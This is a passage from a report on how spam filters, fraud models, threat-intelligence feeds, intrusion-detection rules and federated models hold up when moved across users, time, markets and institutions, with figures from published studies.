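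They tested the method on nine constructed accounts. Seven contained the real mail of employees of Enron, an energy company whose email became public after its collapse, and two contained postings from German newsgroups on travel and architecture. Each account also received spam from a different source. The comparison included an uncorrected filter and three corrected ones:

- One correction for everybody, estimated from all the inboxes pooled together, did about equally well however many messages the new user had.
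- A separate correction for each user reduced the ranking error (1 − AUROC) by 35 to 40% once the user had plenty of mail. With very few messages, it did worse than the pooled correction.
- The common prior reduced the error by about 35% for a brand-new account and by almost 40% once many messages had arrived.

The common prior beat the pooled correction even for an empty inbox, because it could give less weight to unusual accounts such as the German ones. The uncorrected filter already worked well, with an AUROC above 0.99, so a 40% reduction in error would raise it from 0.990 to 0.994. The contest's inboxes were much harder for standard filters. One possible reason for the difference is that Bickel and Scheffer's training data included 500 harmless messages from another Enron employee, so some of it closely resembled the mail in seven of the nine accounts.

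Removing all Enron mail from the training data made the correction less effective. Weighting can make a rare kind of message count for more, but only if the training data contains some examples of it. The same limit would apply to the coding product in the first section if the chatbot data contained no penetration tests.

*Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) shows that users disagree on what spam is, which contradicts another of the method's assumptions. Gray mail is a message that one person reasonably calls spam and another wants, such as a shop's weekly offers. The study concludes that even an optimal filter will do badly on gray mail if it ignores individual preferences. In the terms of the first section, P(Y|X) differs between users, so learning their preferences requires asking them or watching what they do with the messages.

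### Filters that learn from corrections

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by NIST, held spam tests from 2005 to 2007 in which filters did get labels from the user. *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (Cormack, 2007) describes how a filter received one person's or group's mail in order of arrival and scored each message. In the main test, the filter received the correct label immediately, as if the user noticed and corrected every mistake. In a more realistic version, each label arrived only after the filter had scored roughly 1,000 more messages.

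The filter that did best in most tests had an AUROC of 0.9995 on an English collection of about 38,000 messages when it received labels immediately, and 0.998 when labels were delayed. Another team, whose abstract appears in NIST's *Proceedings* (2006), concluded that training a filter in advance on a database of known spam and harmless mail probably did not help. Training elsewhere may not matter much if a filter will soon have plenty of local labels.

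Most filters did even better on a Chinese collection, but each filter learned from Chinese labels as it went along, so the test didn't measure whether English training carried over. The harmless messages also all came from one mailing list and the spam from a spam trap, so a filter could do well just by recognising the list.

TREC also returned to two people's mailboxes from the previous year's test. One had mail from 2003–2004 in the first collection and from 2005–2006 in the second, and its volume of spam had grown by about half. Cormack found the new collections no harder than the old ones and concluded that spammers had not defeated filters that read a message's content. This is encouraging for the general approach, but it isn't evidence that an old filter would still have worked, because the filters learned from new labels throughout. Cormack had also removed enough spam from the 2005–2006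 mail to keep the same ratio of spam to harmless mail.

Mojdeh's experiments on TREC data come closer to testing an old filter, because the filters stopped learning after training. Mojdeh tested them on mail progressively further removed from the training mail: later mail on the same server, mail to other users of that server, and, for filters trained on Enron mail from the 2005 track, a 2007 collection. Mojdeh also tried versions that learned from the unlabelled test messages, to see whether the contest's success would repeat. The table gives the AUROCs.

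| Test mail | Logistic regression | With unlabelled mail | Support vector machine | With unlabelled mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same server, later | 0.9995 | 0.9995 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| Other users, same server | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.989 | 0.757 |
| Different collection | 0.822 | 0.570 | 0.765 | 0.869 |

The filters trained only on labels worked almost as well on mail from the same server up to three months later. Moving them to other users' mail raised the ranking error about twentyfold or more, and moving them to another collection raised it much further. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of harmless mail, the logistic regression filter would catch about 99% of spam in the first row, 83% in the second and 15% in the third. A user whose filter had an AUROC of 0.99 would see many times more spam than one whose filter had an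 AUROC of 0.9995.

Using unlabelled mail mostly made filtering worse. One reason is that the version of the support vector machine that uses unlabelled mail needs an estimate of how much of that mail is spam, and by default it assumes the same share as in the training mail. This assumption was always correct in the contest, where every dataset was half spam, but not in the TREC data. When Mojdeh supplied the true share, the AUROC for other users rose from 0.757 to 0.981, still slightly below the ordinary filter's 0.989. A provider wouldn't know the true share without labelling some mail, which is a serious weakness of the method that the contest's design had hidden.

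### SpamAssassin's shared rules

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter that thousands of mail servers run with the same rules. It applies hundreds of tests to each message, checking, for example, whether the text contains a certain phrase or the date looks wrong. Each matching test adds or subtracts points, and by default the filter marks a message as spam if the total reaches 5.

The project sets the points centrally. Volunteers contribute labelled mail, and the developers fit the points to it, much like the weights of a simple classifier. They distribute the rules and points together, and a server's administrator can fetch corrections with a program called sa-update.

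A rule's pattern transfers better than its points. A phrase from a well-known fraud is suspicious almost anywhere, but its points reflect how often it turned up in the volunteers' spam and harmless mail. SpamAssassin therefore lets administrators change any rule's points in a local file, choose a different threshold, and train a built-in Bayesian filter on their server's own messages.

These local adjustments can greatly reduce the amount of spam a filter misses. When Seewald (2004) refitted the rule points and trained the Bayesian filter on selected mail, the system missed about one-twentieth as much spam as with the default points. Because Seewald made both changes, we can't tell from this figure how much of the reduction came from the points alone.

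Mojdeh found that a personal filter could adapt to a user without asking for any labels. It learned only from a shared filter's decisions about that user's mail, yet it did substantially better than the shared filter. This worked with SpamAssassin and with commercial services. The filters that failed in the table were learning from their own guesses, often after training on other people's mail. Here the guesses came from a separate filter that already worked fairly well in the mailbox, so the personal filter had better guesses to learn from. Shared rules may still have a weakness that personal filters mostly avoid, because spammers can download the rules and test a message against them before sending it.

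### The date rule of January 2010

One SpamAssassin rule added points to messages dated far in the future, since a future date can put spam at the top of an inbox. Grepular's *SpamAssassin 2010 Bug* (2010) reproduces the pattern, which matched any year from 2010 to 2099. The rule was reasonable when the developers wrote it, but on 1 January 2010 it began to match ordinary new mail.

The project's vice president, O'Shea (2010), announced in *NOTICE* that versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.5 were affected and that the rule could add up to 3.6 points to a message. With the default threshold of 5, a legitimate message needed only 1.4 points from other rules to count as spam. Administrators could fix this by running sa-update or by adding a line to their local configuration file that set the rule's points to zero.

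This was a threshold failure like those in the previous section. The rule added the same number of points to nearly all new mail on a given server, spam or not. This barely changed how messages ranked against each other, but it pushed legitimate messages over the threshold and into the spam folder.

The fault reached every server that used the shared rules, but one correction to those rules could fix it everywhere. Grepular noticed the problem when a legitimate message got an unusually high score, and the project released a fix at about 19:00 UTC on the first day. An hour earlier, joey (2010), a reader of the news site LWN, had reported in *Happy New Year from SpamAssassin* that sa-update still seemed to be delivering the broken rule. Servers that didn't fetch updates kept the fault. Commercial filtering appliances built on the same rules also kept it until someone updated them, so steve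 (2010), in *SpamAssassin Problems*, expected wrongful blocking to continue for weeks.

Another LWN reader posted the corrected rule. Its pattern matched any year from 2020 to 2099.

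## How do payment fraud models decay over time and across markets?

The SpamAssassin date rule went wrong because the mail changed while the rule stayed the same. Payment fraud models, which banks and payment companies use to score card payments, face this problem all the time. A model that worked well in spring may catch much less fraud by autumn. Payments are useful to study because the datasets are huge and many cardholders notice charges they didn't make, so a bank eventually hears about many of the frauds its model missed. An AI company has no equivalent source.

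### Three ways the data can change

For card payments, P(x) from the first section is how often each kind of payment occurs, and P(y|x) is the chance that a payment of that kind is fraud. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, use these quantities to classify changes in card data.

When customers change their habits, such as by buying more toys in December, P(x) changes. Lucas and Jurgovsky call this covariate shift if P(y|x) stays the same, meaning that toy purchases are no more likely to be fraudulent than before. The model may still do worse because it now scores many payments of a kind that was rare in its training data.

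Fraudsters may also change their methods. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with ten products, in which fraudsters were targeting product B on 1 March and product G by 15 April. Such a change hardly affects P(x), because fraud is so rare. Suppose 5,000 of a shop's 100,000 purchases are of product G, and 10 of those are fraudulent. If fraudsters switch 100 purchases from B to G, G's share of purchases rises only from 5% to 5.1%, but its fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 2.2%.

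Finally, the same behaviour can come to mean something different. Before 2020, a first online order from someone who had always shopped in person could have been a useful warning sign. During the Covid lockdowns many genuine customers started shopping online, so such an order became weaker evidence of fraud, even if fraudsters carried on exactly as before. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(fraud | x) = P(x | fraud) · P(fraud) / P(x)

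If genuine customers make one kind of payment ten times as often and nothing else changes, the chance that such a payment is fraudulent falls to about a tenth of what it was. The three causes therefore overlap, because a change in customers' habits can also change P(y|x).

### How different is a Sunday from a Monday?

Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019), in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, measured changes in P(x) without using fraud labels. They used in-shop payments made with Belgian cards between 1 March and 31 May 2015. For each pair of the 92 days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to tell which day a payment came from, and tested it on 5,000 others from each. The better the classifier does, the more the two days' payments differ, and if it does no better than chance, the days look alike.

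The days fell into four groups: ordinary working days, Saturdays and most Fridays, Sundays and public holidays, and weekdays in the Easter school holidays. Sundays in May were still grouped with Sundays in March, so much of the shift was a weekly cycle. One full week of training data covers most of these conditions.

Lucas and colleagues then tested whether adding the type of day as an input improved a fraud model. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision across all detection rates. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence of fraud, so a low value can still be far better than guessing. Adding the type of day raised the average AUPRC from 0.199 to 0.204. It helped in three of the five test weeks and hurt in the other two, so the gain could easily be chance.

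The first week of the school holidays had the lowest AUROC of the five (0.914) but the second-highest AUPRC. A bank therefore can't use a clear change in how people shop to measure how much worse its fraud model has become, although a later section covers such changes as warning signs.

### How much accuracy do models lose?

Mao and colleagues, several of whom worked at Microsoft, found that a fixed model did much worse on purchases from outside the period of its training data than on purchases from within it. They published these results only as curves, without giving the numbers. A company that tests a model only on held-out purchases from the training period would miss this loss, just as Pfahringer's cross-validation missed the spam filter's errors in a new inbox.

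To slow the decay, they left the model's weights unchanged and updated some of its inputs every day. These inputs included the fraud rate over the last four and eight weeks for the same product, email domain or billing country. If fraudsters moved to product G, its rate would rise and the model could respond without retraining. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the new inputs raised detection by about 2% for one business and 12% for another, relative to the fixed model. However, this test split the purchases at random, so training and test purchases came from the same weeks. It shows that the inputs are useful but doesn't measure how well they slow decay. A separate chart suggests a smaller loss outside the training period, but again the paper gives no figures.

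Newer studies measure the decay, which varies a lot by model. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) tested two models on later payments in IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online transactions. The AUROC of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell by only 0.002, to 0.900. The AUROC of an LSTM, a neural network that reads payments as a sequence, fell by 0.063, to 0.858.

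How much a model appears to decay also depends heavily on the measure used. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), AUROC fell from 0.977 in validation to 0.853 in a later test period, while average precision, which is very similar to AUPRC, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions also became rarer, which may explain part of the drop in average precision.

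*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested anomaly detectors, which flag unusual transactions, over four successive periods. Their area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell by 45 to 49%. The largest decline came between the second and third periods. The fraud rate also fell then, from 3.49% to 3.13%, but that would lower precision by only about a tenth. Retrained versions declined too, though their AUPRC was 1 to 9% higher than the fixed version's in every period.

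### Worldline's move into a new country

Worldline, a French payments company, worked with the Université Libre de Bruxelles for three years on using its fraud detection in a country where it had little labelled data. *Transfer Learning Strategies for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Lebichot, Verhelst and colleagues, 2021) reports the main experiment. *Transfer Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Siblini, Coter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the work got from research to production.

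The data covered 183 days of online payments in two countries, whose names Worldline kept confidential. The data included about 143 million payments from the source country, 0.13% of them fraudulent, and about 60 million from the target country, 0.21% of them fraudulent. The researchers used 91 days for training, 10 for choosing settings and 82 for testing. They mainly measured how many of the 100 highest-scoring cards each day were actually compromised, because Worldline's investigators could check about 100 cards a day.

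To imitate a new market, the researchers hid more and more of the target country's labels. At the extreme they kept 0.01%, which left fewer than five actual labels, presumably of frauds. They treated all the other payments as genuine, which is a wrong label for only about two payments in 1,000. They tested 15 methods, most of them the same strategy applied to two kinds of classifier. The main strategies were:

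- reusing the source country's model unchanged
- training from scratch on the target country's labels
- training on both countries together, with an input that marks the country
- giving a new model the old model's score as an extra input
- repeatedly adjusting how much each source payment counts, using the errors on target payments
- training naive Bayes, the simple method from the spam contest, on source payments only
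- averaging the naive Bayes score with the score of the model trained on both countries.

The paper also tests most strategies with rescaled inputs. Suppose €200 is larger than 95% of payments in the source country, while €80 is larger than 95% in the target country. Rescaling turns the source country's €200 into €80, so that equally unusual payments have the same value in both countries. This requires payments from the target country but no fraud labels.

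Reusing the source country's neural network unchanged did worst. Training from scratch worked about as well as the other methods when all the labels were available, but its performance was among those that fell most as labels became scarce. Lebichot and colleagues report these comparisons as charts and rankings, so they give no single percentage for the gain over training from scratch. Siblini and colleagues report that the averaged model did around 15% better than reusing the source model without target labels.

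With very few labels from the target country, the best method was naive Bayes trained on the source country alone. The worst was another model trained without target labels, which was much more complex and did not use rescaled inputs. Lebichot and colleagues suggest that naive Bayes transfers well because it learns what fraudulent and genuine payments each look like, rather than a boundary between them. With more labels, methods that used both countries did better. The averaged model was the safest choice overall, because it could give more weight to naive Bayes at first and more to the other model as labels became available.

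Worldline adopted this combination, although the two 2021 papers differ on whether it was already in production or still being moved into it. It runs in a new market only until Worldline has enough local labels to train an ordinary model there.

To move from research to production, the team had to confirm the results on larger datasets, handle changed data formats and new inputs, and rewrite the research code. Contracts can also require a minimum performance, for example that more than a third of alerts be actual fraud. A transferred model could rank payments well and still miss that minimum if it keeps its old alert threshold.

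### Late labels and missing labels

A fraud model learns from labels, which come from two main sources. Investigators check some of the payments the system flags, often by calling the cardholder, and can label them within hours. Cardholders report other frauds by disputing the charge. According to Mao and colleagues, the shop may not receive such a dispute for weeks or months.

If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, the company labels it genuine. A fraud that the model missed and the cardholder never noticed therefore goes into the training data as a genuine payment.

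Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how these delays affect fraud detection, using about 55 million European online payments from August 2014 to May 2015. They assumed that investigators check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrive after 15 days. The table gives the average number of compromised cards among the 100 checked.

| Training data | Compromised cards per 100 checked |
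|---|---|
| 15 days of payments, never updated | 23 |
| 15 days of payments, updated daily with late labels | 24 |
| Latest 15 days, if every label arrived at once | 31 |
| Investigators' checks from the last 30 days | 36 |
| Average of the second and fourth models | 38 |

The model updated daily with late labels found only one more compromised card per day than the model that was never updated. The second and third models both learned from 15 days of payments, so the seven-card difference between them is roughly the effect of the delay. The third model is hypothetical, because no company gets every label immediately.

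The model trained only on investigators' checks did surprisingly well, because those checks are recent and cover the kind of payment that investigators will see next. It was much worse at ranking all payments. In a version with a seven-day delay, its AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for the model trained on late labels.

### How a model can go blind to a new fraud

Suppose a shop uses a model to score purchases for fraud risk, and its investigators check the 100 highest-scoring purchases each week. The model has learned to give large electronics orders high scores, so all 100 are electronics orders, and 60 turn out to be fraudulent. Then a new group starts buying gift cards with stolen card details. The shop also sells 2,000 gift cards a week to genuine customers, and the model gives all gift cards low scores.

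| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics frauds caught | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Gift-card frauds missed | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Precision of the flags | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detection rate | 86% | 55% | 23% |

If the shop retrains the model each week on the purchases that investigators checked, the new training data contains no gift-card purchases, so nothing in it would raise their scores. If the shop also treats unchecked purchases as genuine, it trains the model on thousands of examples suggesting that gift cards are always safe. By week 3, about 9% of gift-card purchases are fraudulent, but precision hasn't changed. The shop will find out when cardholders start disputing the charges, which could take another month or more.

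Reweighting the training data helped Bickel and Scheffer's spam filters, but it doesn't easily fix this problem. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a similar correction on a model trained only on payments that investigators had checked, and the number of compromised cards it found fell from 32 to 26 per 100. The correction gives the least weight to the payments most likely to be checked, which are also the most likely to be fraudulent. It worked when the researchers instead picked training payments at random from those above €500. In the gift-card example, it would fail because there are no checked gift cards to give more weight to.

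Investigators could check some low-scoring purchases at random. In week 3, checking 50 random gift-card purchases would probably turn up four or five frauds. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider random checks unrealistic because each one takes time away from a more suspicious payment. That is a real drawback, but in this example 50 checks would reveal fraud that the shop otherwise wouldn't hear about for weeks.

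### Should companies retrain every day?

The best evidence for frequent updates comes from another Worldline dataset, with about 50 million online payments over five months. *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues, 2021) compared models rebuilt from scratch on the latest two months of data with models that kept their weights and continued training on new payments.

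| Method | AUPRC | Compromised cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.7% | 20.4 |
| Rebuilt every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2 |
| Rebuilt every day | 10.0% | 22.8 |
| Continued every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3 |
| Continued every 7 days | 10.3% | 23.0 |
| Continued every day | 10.2% | 23.2 |

Rebuilding the model daily was clearly better than rebuilding it monthly, which was no better than not updating it. But a model that continued training once a month did nearly as well as one that did so daily, so fresh data can't fully explain the gain, and keeping what the model had already learned seems to have helped too. AUPRC rose by about half, but investigators would find only about three more compromised cards a day.

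Continuing to train a model also takes less time than rebuilding it (half a second for a daily update, compared with 95 seconds), and the company doesn't have to keep months of sensitive payment data. Rescaling new payments to match the old ones had helped models carry over between countries, but it made almost no difference to how well they carried over to later payments.

One argument against very frequent retraining is that the newest labels are the least reliable. If half of all disputes take more than a week to arrive, half of last week's undetected frauds still look genuine. In Mao and colleagues' charts, recent fraud rates look too low until the remaining disputes come in. The Worldline experiments avoided this by leaving out the latest seven days of data, but the model then learns about a new fraud at least a week late.

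A model can also forget old kinds of fraud as it learns new ones. Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, tested for this by running later versions of each model on data from earlier days. For example, if a model found 30 compromised cards for 1 June just after learning from that day's labels, but its August version found only 24 for the same day, it would have lost 20%. By this measure, models that simply continued training forgot a lot. They also found that data from some days could persistently mislead such a model.

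The researchers recommend a compromise: after initial training, most of the neural network stays fixed and only the last layer keeps learning. A bad day's data can't damage the fixed part, and the last layer can recover faster. On new payments, this network found 25.0 compromised cards per 100 checked, compared with 23.0 for one that updated every layer and 20.5 for one that never changed. When the researchers averaged ten networks of each kind, the advantage over full updating shrank to about one card per 100 (25.4 against 24.3), too small to be statistically clear.

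Retaining old fraud patterns helps a model only if those patterns recur. Five months of data is too little to test whether a model that retains patterns from one Christmas will catch more of the same frauds the next, and Lebichot and colleagues leave that test to future work.

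## What holds up when institutions share rules, lists and models?

Worldline owned both the fraud model it moved and the payments in the new country. Separate organisations also share detection tools, because each bank or security firm sees only the misuse that reaches its own customers. They share lists of exact identifiers, hand-written rules, scores computed from pooled data, and models that several organisations train together. Researchers have measured the lists and hand-written rules on real networks. Two prominent trials of pooled scores and jointly trained models used artificial transactions, so their results are much less certain.

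### Lists of suspicious addresses

Security firms use the term "indicator of compromise" for an identifier seen in an attack, such as an IP address, a web domain or a file hash. A feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. Some feeds are free, some are shared within trusted groups, and some are expensive.

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of IP addresses over nearly eight months from December 2017. Most addresses appeared in only one feed in their category, though many should have appeared in several if the feeds were all watching the same attackers. The share found in only one feed was 73% for addresses reported for scanning the internet for weaknesses, 88% for password guessing, and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and malware servers.

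Paying for a threat intelligence (TI) feed doesn't solve this. *A different cup of TI?* found almost no overlap between the indicators from two leading vendors, or between theirs and those in four large open feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other, on average.

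Vendors watch different customers, which lowers the overlap between their lists even if each vendor covers its own customers well. Low overlap could also mean that every vendor misses nearly everything. If each list were a random sample of a group's addresses, and 4% of one vendor's list also appeared on another's, the second vendor would have found about 4% of the group's addresses.

Li and colleagues could check the coverage of scanning feeds directly. They used a network telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that tries many of them is probably scanning. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them. The feeds contained only about 10% of the scanners that contacted more than 10,000 telescope addresses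 in a day. Most feeds also listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first detected it. A company that checks its traffic against these feeds and finds no match therefore learns very little about whether it is being scanned.

The matches can also be wrong. Of the 47 feeds, 33 listed at least one address that was unreachable over the internet at the time, and a few listed addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing. One paid malware feed contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, which serve many websites from shared machines. Blocking such an address cuts off harmless sites along with the malicious one. An investigator who checks a wrong match by hand loses a few minutes, but a firewall that blocks every match automatically could stop staff from working.

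Addresses also change hands, so a correct entry can become wrong. Li and colleagues treated entries as valid for 30 days when a feed gave no expiry date, but how long entries actually last varies a lot. When they compared the feeds with data from two years earlier, three malware feeds still shared more than 40% of their entries with the older data, while all but one of the botnet feeds (lists of hijacked computers) shared none.

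### How a hash list spreads labels

A file has the same hash on every computer, so a correctly labelled malware hash is about the most portable detection rule there is. Like other exact signatures, it misses altered copies.

Wrong labels carry over between institutions just as easily as correct ones. Li and colleagues also studied eight feeds of malware hashes, none of which ever removed entries. The largest, from a sharing platform run by Facebook, had 944,257 hashes, and roughly 1,000 of them were for known software. Known files in the feeds included versions of Microsoft Office, Windows updates and the Windows calculator. Li and colleagues suggest that malware had injected itself into these programs while they were running, and that users then reported them. The error affects only about 0.1% of the list, but a company that automatically deleted every match could remove Office from all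 its computers.

Other labels are hard to check. Li and colleagues looked up a sample of 80,000 hashes from the same feed on VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners on each file. About half of the files were there, but no scanner had flagged them. Li and colleagues think these may be threats that mainly affect Facebook, such as malicious browser extensions, but they could also be harmless, and a firm that imported the list couldn't tell which.

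Online platforms use hash lists to find known images of child abuse and terrorist propaganda. An ordinary file hash changes completely if someone resizes a picture, so platforms often use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. An upload x matches a listed image y if

d(h(x), h(y)) ≤ t,

where h gives the hash, d measures how different two hashes are, and t is the largest difference that counts as a match. Raising t catches more edited copies but also more unrelated pictures, so members that share a hash list still have a threshold to choose.

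If a moderator at one platform correctly labels an abuse image on a shared list, ten other platforms can remove copies without anyone looking at the image again. But if the moderator labels a news photograph of a bombing as propaganda, all ten may remove that too. Their removals could look like independent confirmation, even though they all follow from one person's decision. The list needs to record who made each decision and let members withdraw it. A withdrawal helps only the platforms that fetch the update, as with SpamAssassin's date rule.

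The photograph could also be propaganda in one post and journalism in another. Its hash is the same in both, so even a perfect matching system can't distinguish them. Hash lists work best for material that is forbidden no matter who posts it or why, and child abuse images come much closer to meeting that condition than photographs like this one.

### Which intrusion rules ever fired?

Hand-written rules can catch things that no list contains yet. An intrusion-detection rule raises an alert when a certain pattern appears in network traffic, such as a request for a particular administrator page. Many companies pay a security provider to run such rules on their networks, so the same rule may run in hundreds of deployments.

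Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied a provider of this kind, which used rules from two commercial vendors and wrote some of its own. The rules totaled about 130,000, and the alert records covered nine years. The table shows the number of alerts and different rules involved at each stage.

| | Alerts | Rules that raised them |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 62.3 million | 19,744 |
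| Part of an incident that analysts investigated | 735,262 | 6,720 |
| Part of an incident that posed a risk to the client | 157,388 | 2,618 |
| Part of a successful break-in | 734 | 80 |

About 85% of the rules never fired, and 0.5% of the rules produced 80% of the alerts. The 85% is approximate because the alert records end in 2018, the same year the histories of the purchased rules begin, so some rules may have had little or no chance to fire.

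A rule that never fires may still be a good one, since the attack it describes may never have reached these clients. It takes little effort to keep, and analysts told Vermeer and colleagues that they rarely deleted old rules, because an attacker might still use an old tool. But anyone importing a rule that never fires can't tell from that alone whether the attack is rare or the rule can't recognise its current form.

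Rules written by the provider did better than purchased ones. They made up 3% of all rules but contributed to 27% of the incidents that analysts judged genuine. On average, 74% of the incidents involving one of the provider's rules were genuine, compared with 68% and 65% for the two vendors' rules. The provider also judged the incidents, which may have favored its own rules a little. But its staff knew the clients and aimed their rules at threats that the vendors had neglected, so those rules should have some advantage anyway.

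### One rule set on two networks

In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at two clients of another provider, a large educational institution with more than 50,000 internal addresses and an IT company with just under 5,000. The institution had about ten times as many addresses but more than 50 times as many alerts (over 28 million versus almost 500,000). Some of this gap may reflect where the provider placed its sensors.

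The provider had about 290,000 rule versions. Excluding some 9,000 used only as background information, 791 of these fired in 390 days. In the same period, the provider reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded. The alert totals include alerts from rules that the provider had already switched off for being too noisy, so its analysts faced fewer alerts than the totals suggest.

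Teuwen and colleagues distinguish noise that appears on most networks from noise that depends on the particular network. One rule flags any request for the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for running websites. Attackers request that page on all sorts of servers, most of which don't run ColdFusion, so the rule is noisy almost anywhere. Another rule flags web requests made with the default settings of the programming language Go, because some malware uses them. It may raise few alerts on one network but, on another, raise one for every request made by a single harmless program. The vendor could fix the first rule for everyone, but it can't know which harmless programs each client runs.

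The suggested fix for the ColdFusion rule is to check the server's reply and raise an alert only if the server granted access. The rule would then depend much less on how often strangers try the page. In their statistical comparison, Teuwen and colleagues found that rules that ignore whether an attack succeeded caused significantly more unnecessary work. However, with a rule that waits for success, the provider learns of the attack only once the attacker is in.

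Some old rules transferred well. Ten of the 42 incidents were caught only by rules that nobody had updated for at least two years. One rule, from 2014, looked for the random-looking web addresses that the Zeus malware generated to contact its operators. It caught a different infection that used a similar method. The rule's author had described the general form of the addresses instead of listing them, and had limited how often the rule could raise an alert.

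But four incidents were caught only by rules less than a week old, so a client that stopped fetching updates would have missed them. Rules that matched known malicious domain names helped detect 32 of the 42 incidents, even though such simple identifiers cover little of the threat. That share is probably unusually high, because the sensors at the larger client mostly watched domain-name lookups.

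None of this gives a detection rate. The provider believed it had missed no incidents within its monitoring scope, but it based that belief on its dealings with customers, who may not have noticed every break-in either.

### How analysts adapt shared rules

In *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage these rules at nine organisations. The interviewees seldom rewrite a purchased rule for a client, because the vendor's next update would overwrite the change. If a rule produces too many unhelpful alerts, they switch it off and lose whatever it might have caught. Three of the organisations instead write a separate rule set for each client. Two of those use fewer than 100 rules per client, chosen together with the client.

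One vendor wrote a rule that raised an alert on any use of SMB1, an outdated way of sharing files, because attackers can exploit it. When one provider imported the rule, it flooded analysts with alerts because many companies still used SMB1 for ordinary work. SMB1 was a security risk, but its use was a poor sign of an attack in progress.

Before releasing its own rules to every client, the same provider tries them on several of its biggest customers. If a new rule raises few alerts there, the provider assumes that it won't raise too many elsewhere. This is a sensible way to avoid the worst excesses, since big networks carry many kinds of traffic. However, a small client with an unusual program could still get too many alerts, and a rule that detects nothing would also pass the test. Only three of the 17 interviewees named missed attacks as a main concern, while 16 mentioned false positives.

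Public rules also keep changing. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced 6,859 rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. About 56% had their detection logic changed at least once. Between a quarter and a third of the rules alternated between edits to catch more attacks and edits to reduce false alarms. Different users may have been asking for different things, but this is a guess, because public histories don't record how each organisation tuned its own copy.

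### Why banks want to pool data

The main argument for pooling is that offenders move between institutions. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) describes how British fraudsters turn to smaller banks and payment firms with weaker controls when one institution improves its defences. A small bank could then face a fraud that a larger one has been studying for months. In response to this problem, the company Jaywing set up a syndicate in 2004 in which major banks shared data on fraudulent applications, and used the data to build detection models.

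Pooling also helps with frauds that are rare everywhere. If each of 13 banks has seen 12 cases of a new fraud, none of them has much to train a model on, but together they have 156.

A further reason applies to money laundering, where the suspicious pattern can span several banks. Suppose a criminal sends money from an account at bank A to one at bank B, then on to bank C in another country, and finally back to a company at bank A. Bank B sees one payment arrive and another leave, as happens in most accounts. The suspicious pattern is the loop, and no single bank has the data to see it.

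The simplest solution is for every bank to send its payment records to a central body, which scores accounts using the combined data. Privacy law and competition between banks make this difficult, so many banks are interested in federated learning.

### Federated learning, step by step

Federated learning lets several institutions train one model without handing over their customers' records. A typical version works like this:

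1. A coordinator sends every bank the same starting model.
2. Each bank trains its copy for a short time on its own labelled payments.
3. The banks send back their updated weights. They may encrypt these or add random noise, because weights can reveal something about the data behind them.
4. The coordinator averages the weights and sends the new model to every bank.
5. They repeat the process until the model stops improving.

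The usual average gives each bank influence in proportion to its data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is a weight after training at bank k, nₖ is that bank's number of payments, and n is the total. Suppose a large bank has 8 million payments, a medium one 1.5 million and a small one 500,000, so they count for 80%, 15% and 5% of the average. If local training at these banks sets the same weight to 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the joint model gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.30, which is close to the large bank's value and far from the small bank's.

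The banks also have to record payments in the same way and agree on what counts as fraud. If one bank counts payments that customers were tricked into making as fraud and another doesn't, the joint model learns a mixture of the two definitions. Mistaken labels spread through the model as they do through a hash list, but they are harder to trace and correct, because the other members never see them and there is no single entry to delete.

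### Two trials with artificial transactions

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, worked with 13 financial institutions on data-sharing trials, including one of federated learning. That trial used 10 million artificial transactions, and the joint model was twice as effective at detecting known fraud as a model trained on one institution's data, according to FinTech Global's *Swift AI tests double fraud detection success* (2025).

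"Twice as effective" is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If it means twice the detection rate, the single-institution model caught at most half of the fraud, and a bank's real system might do better. The comparison is still useful because it tests whether training with others beats training alone. The result depends on how the designers spread the artificial frauds among the banks. Sharing would help a lot if every bank had a few examples of each fraud, but much less if each bank had its own kinds of fraud. TechIntelPro reports that Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase.

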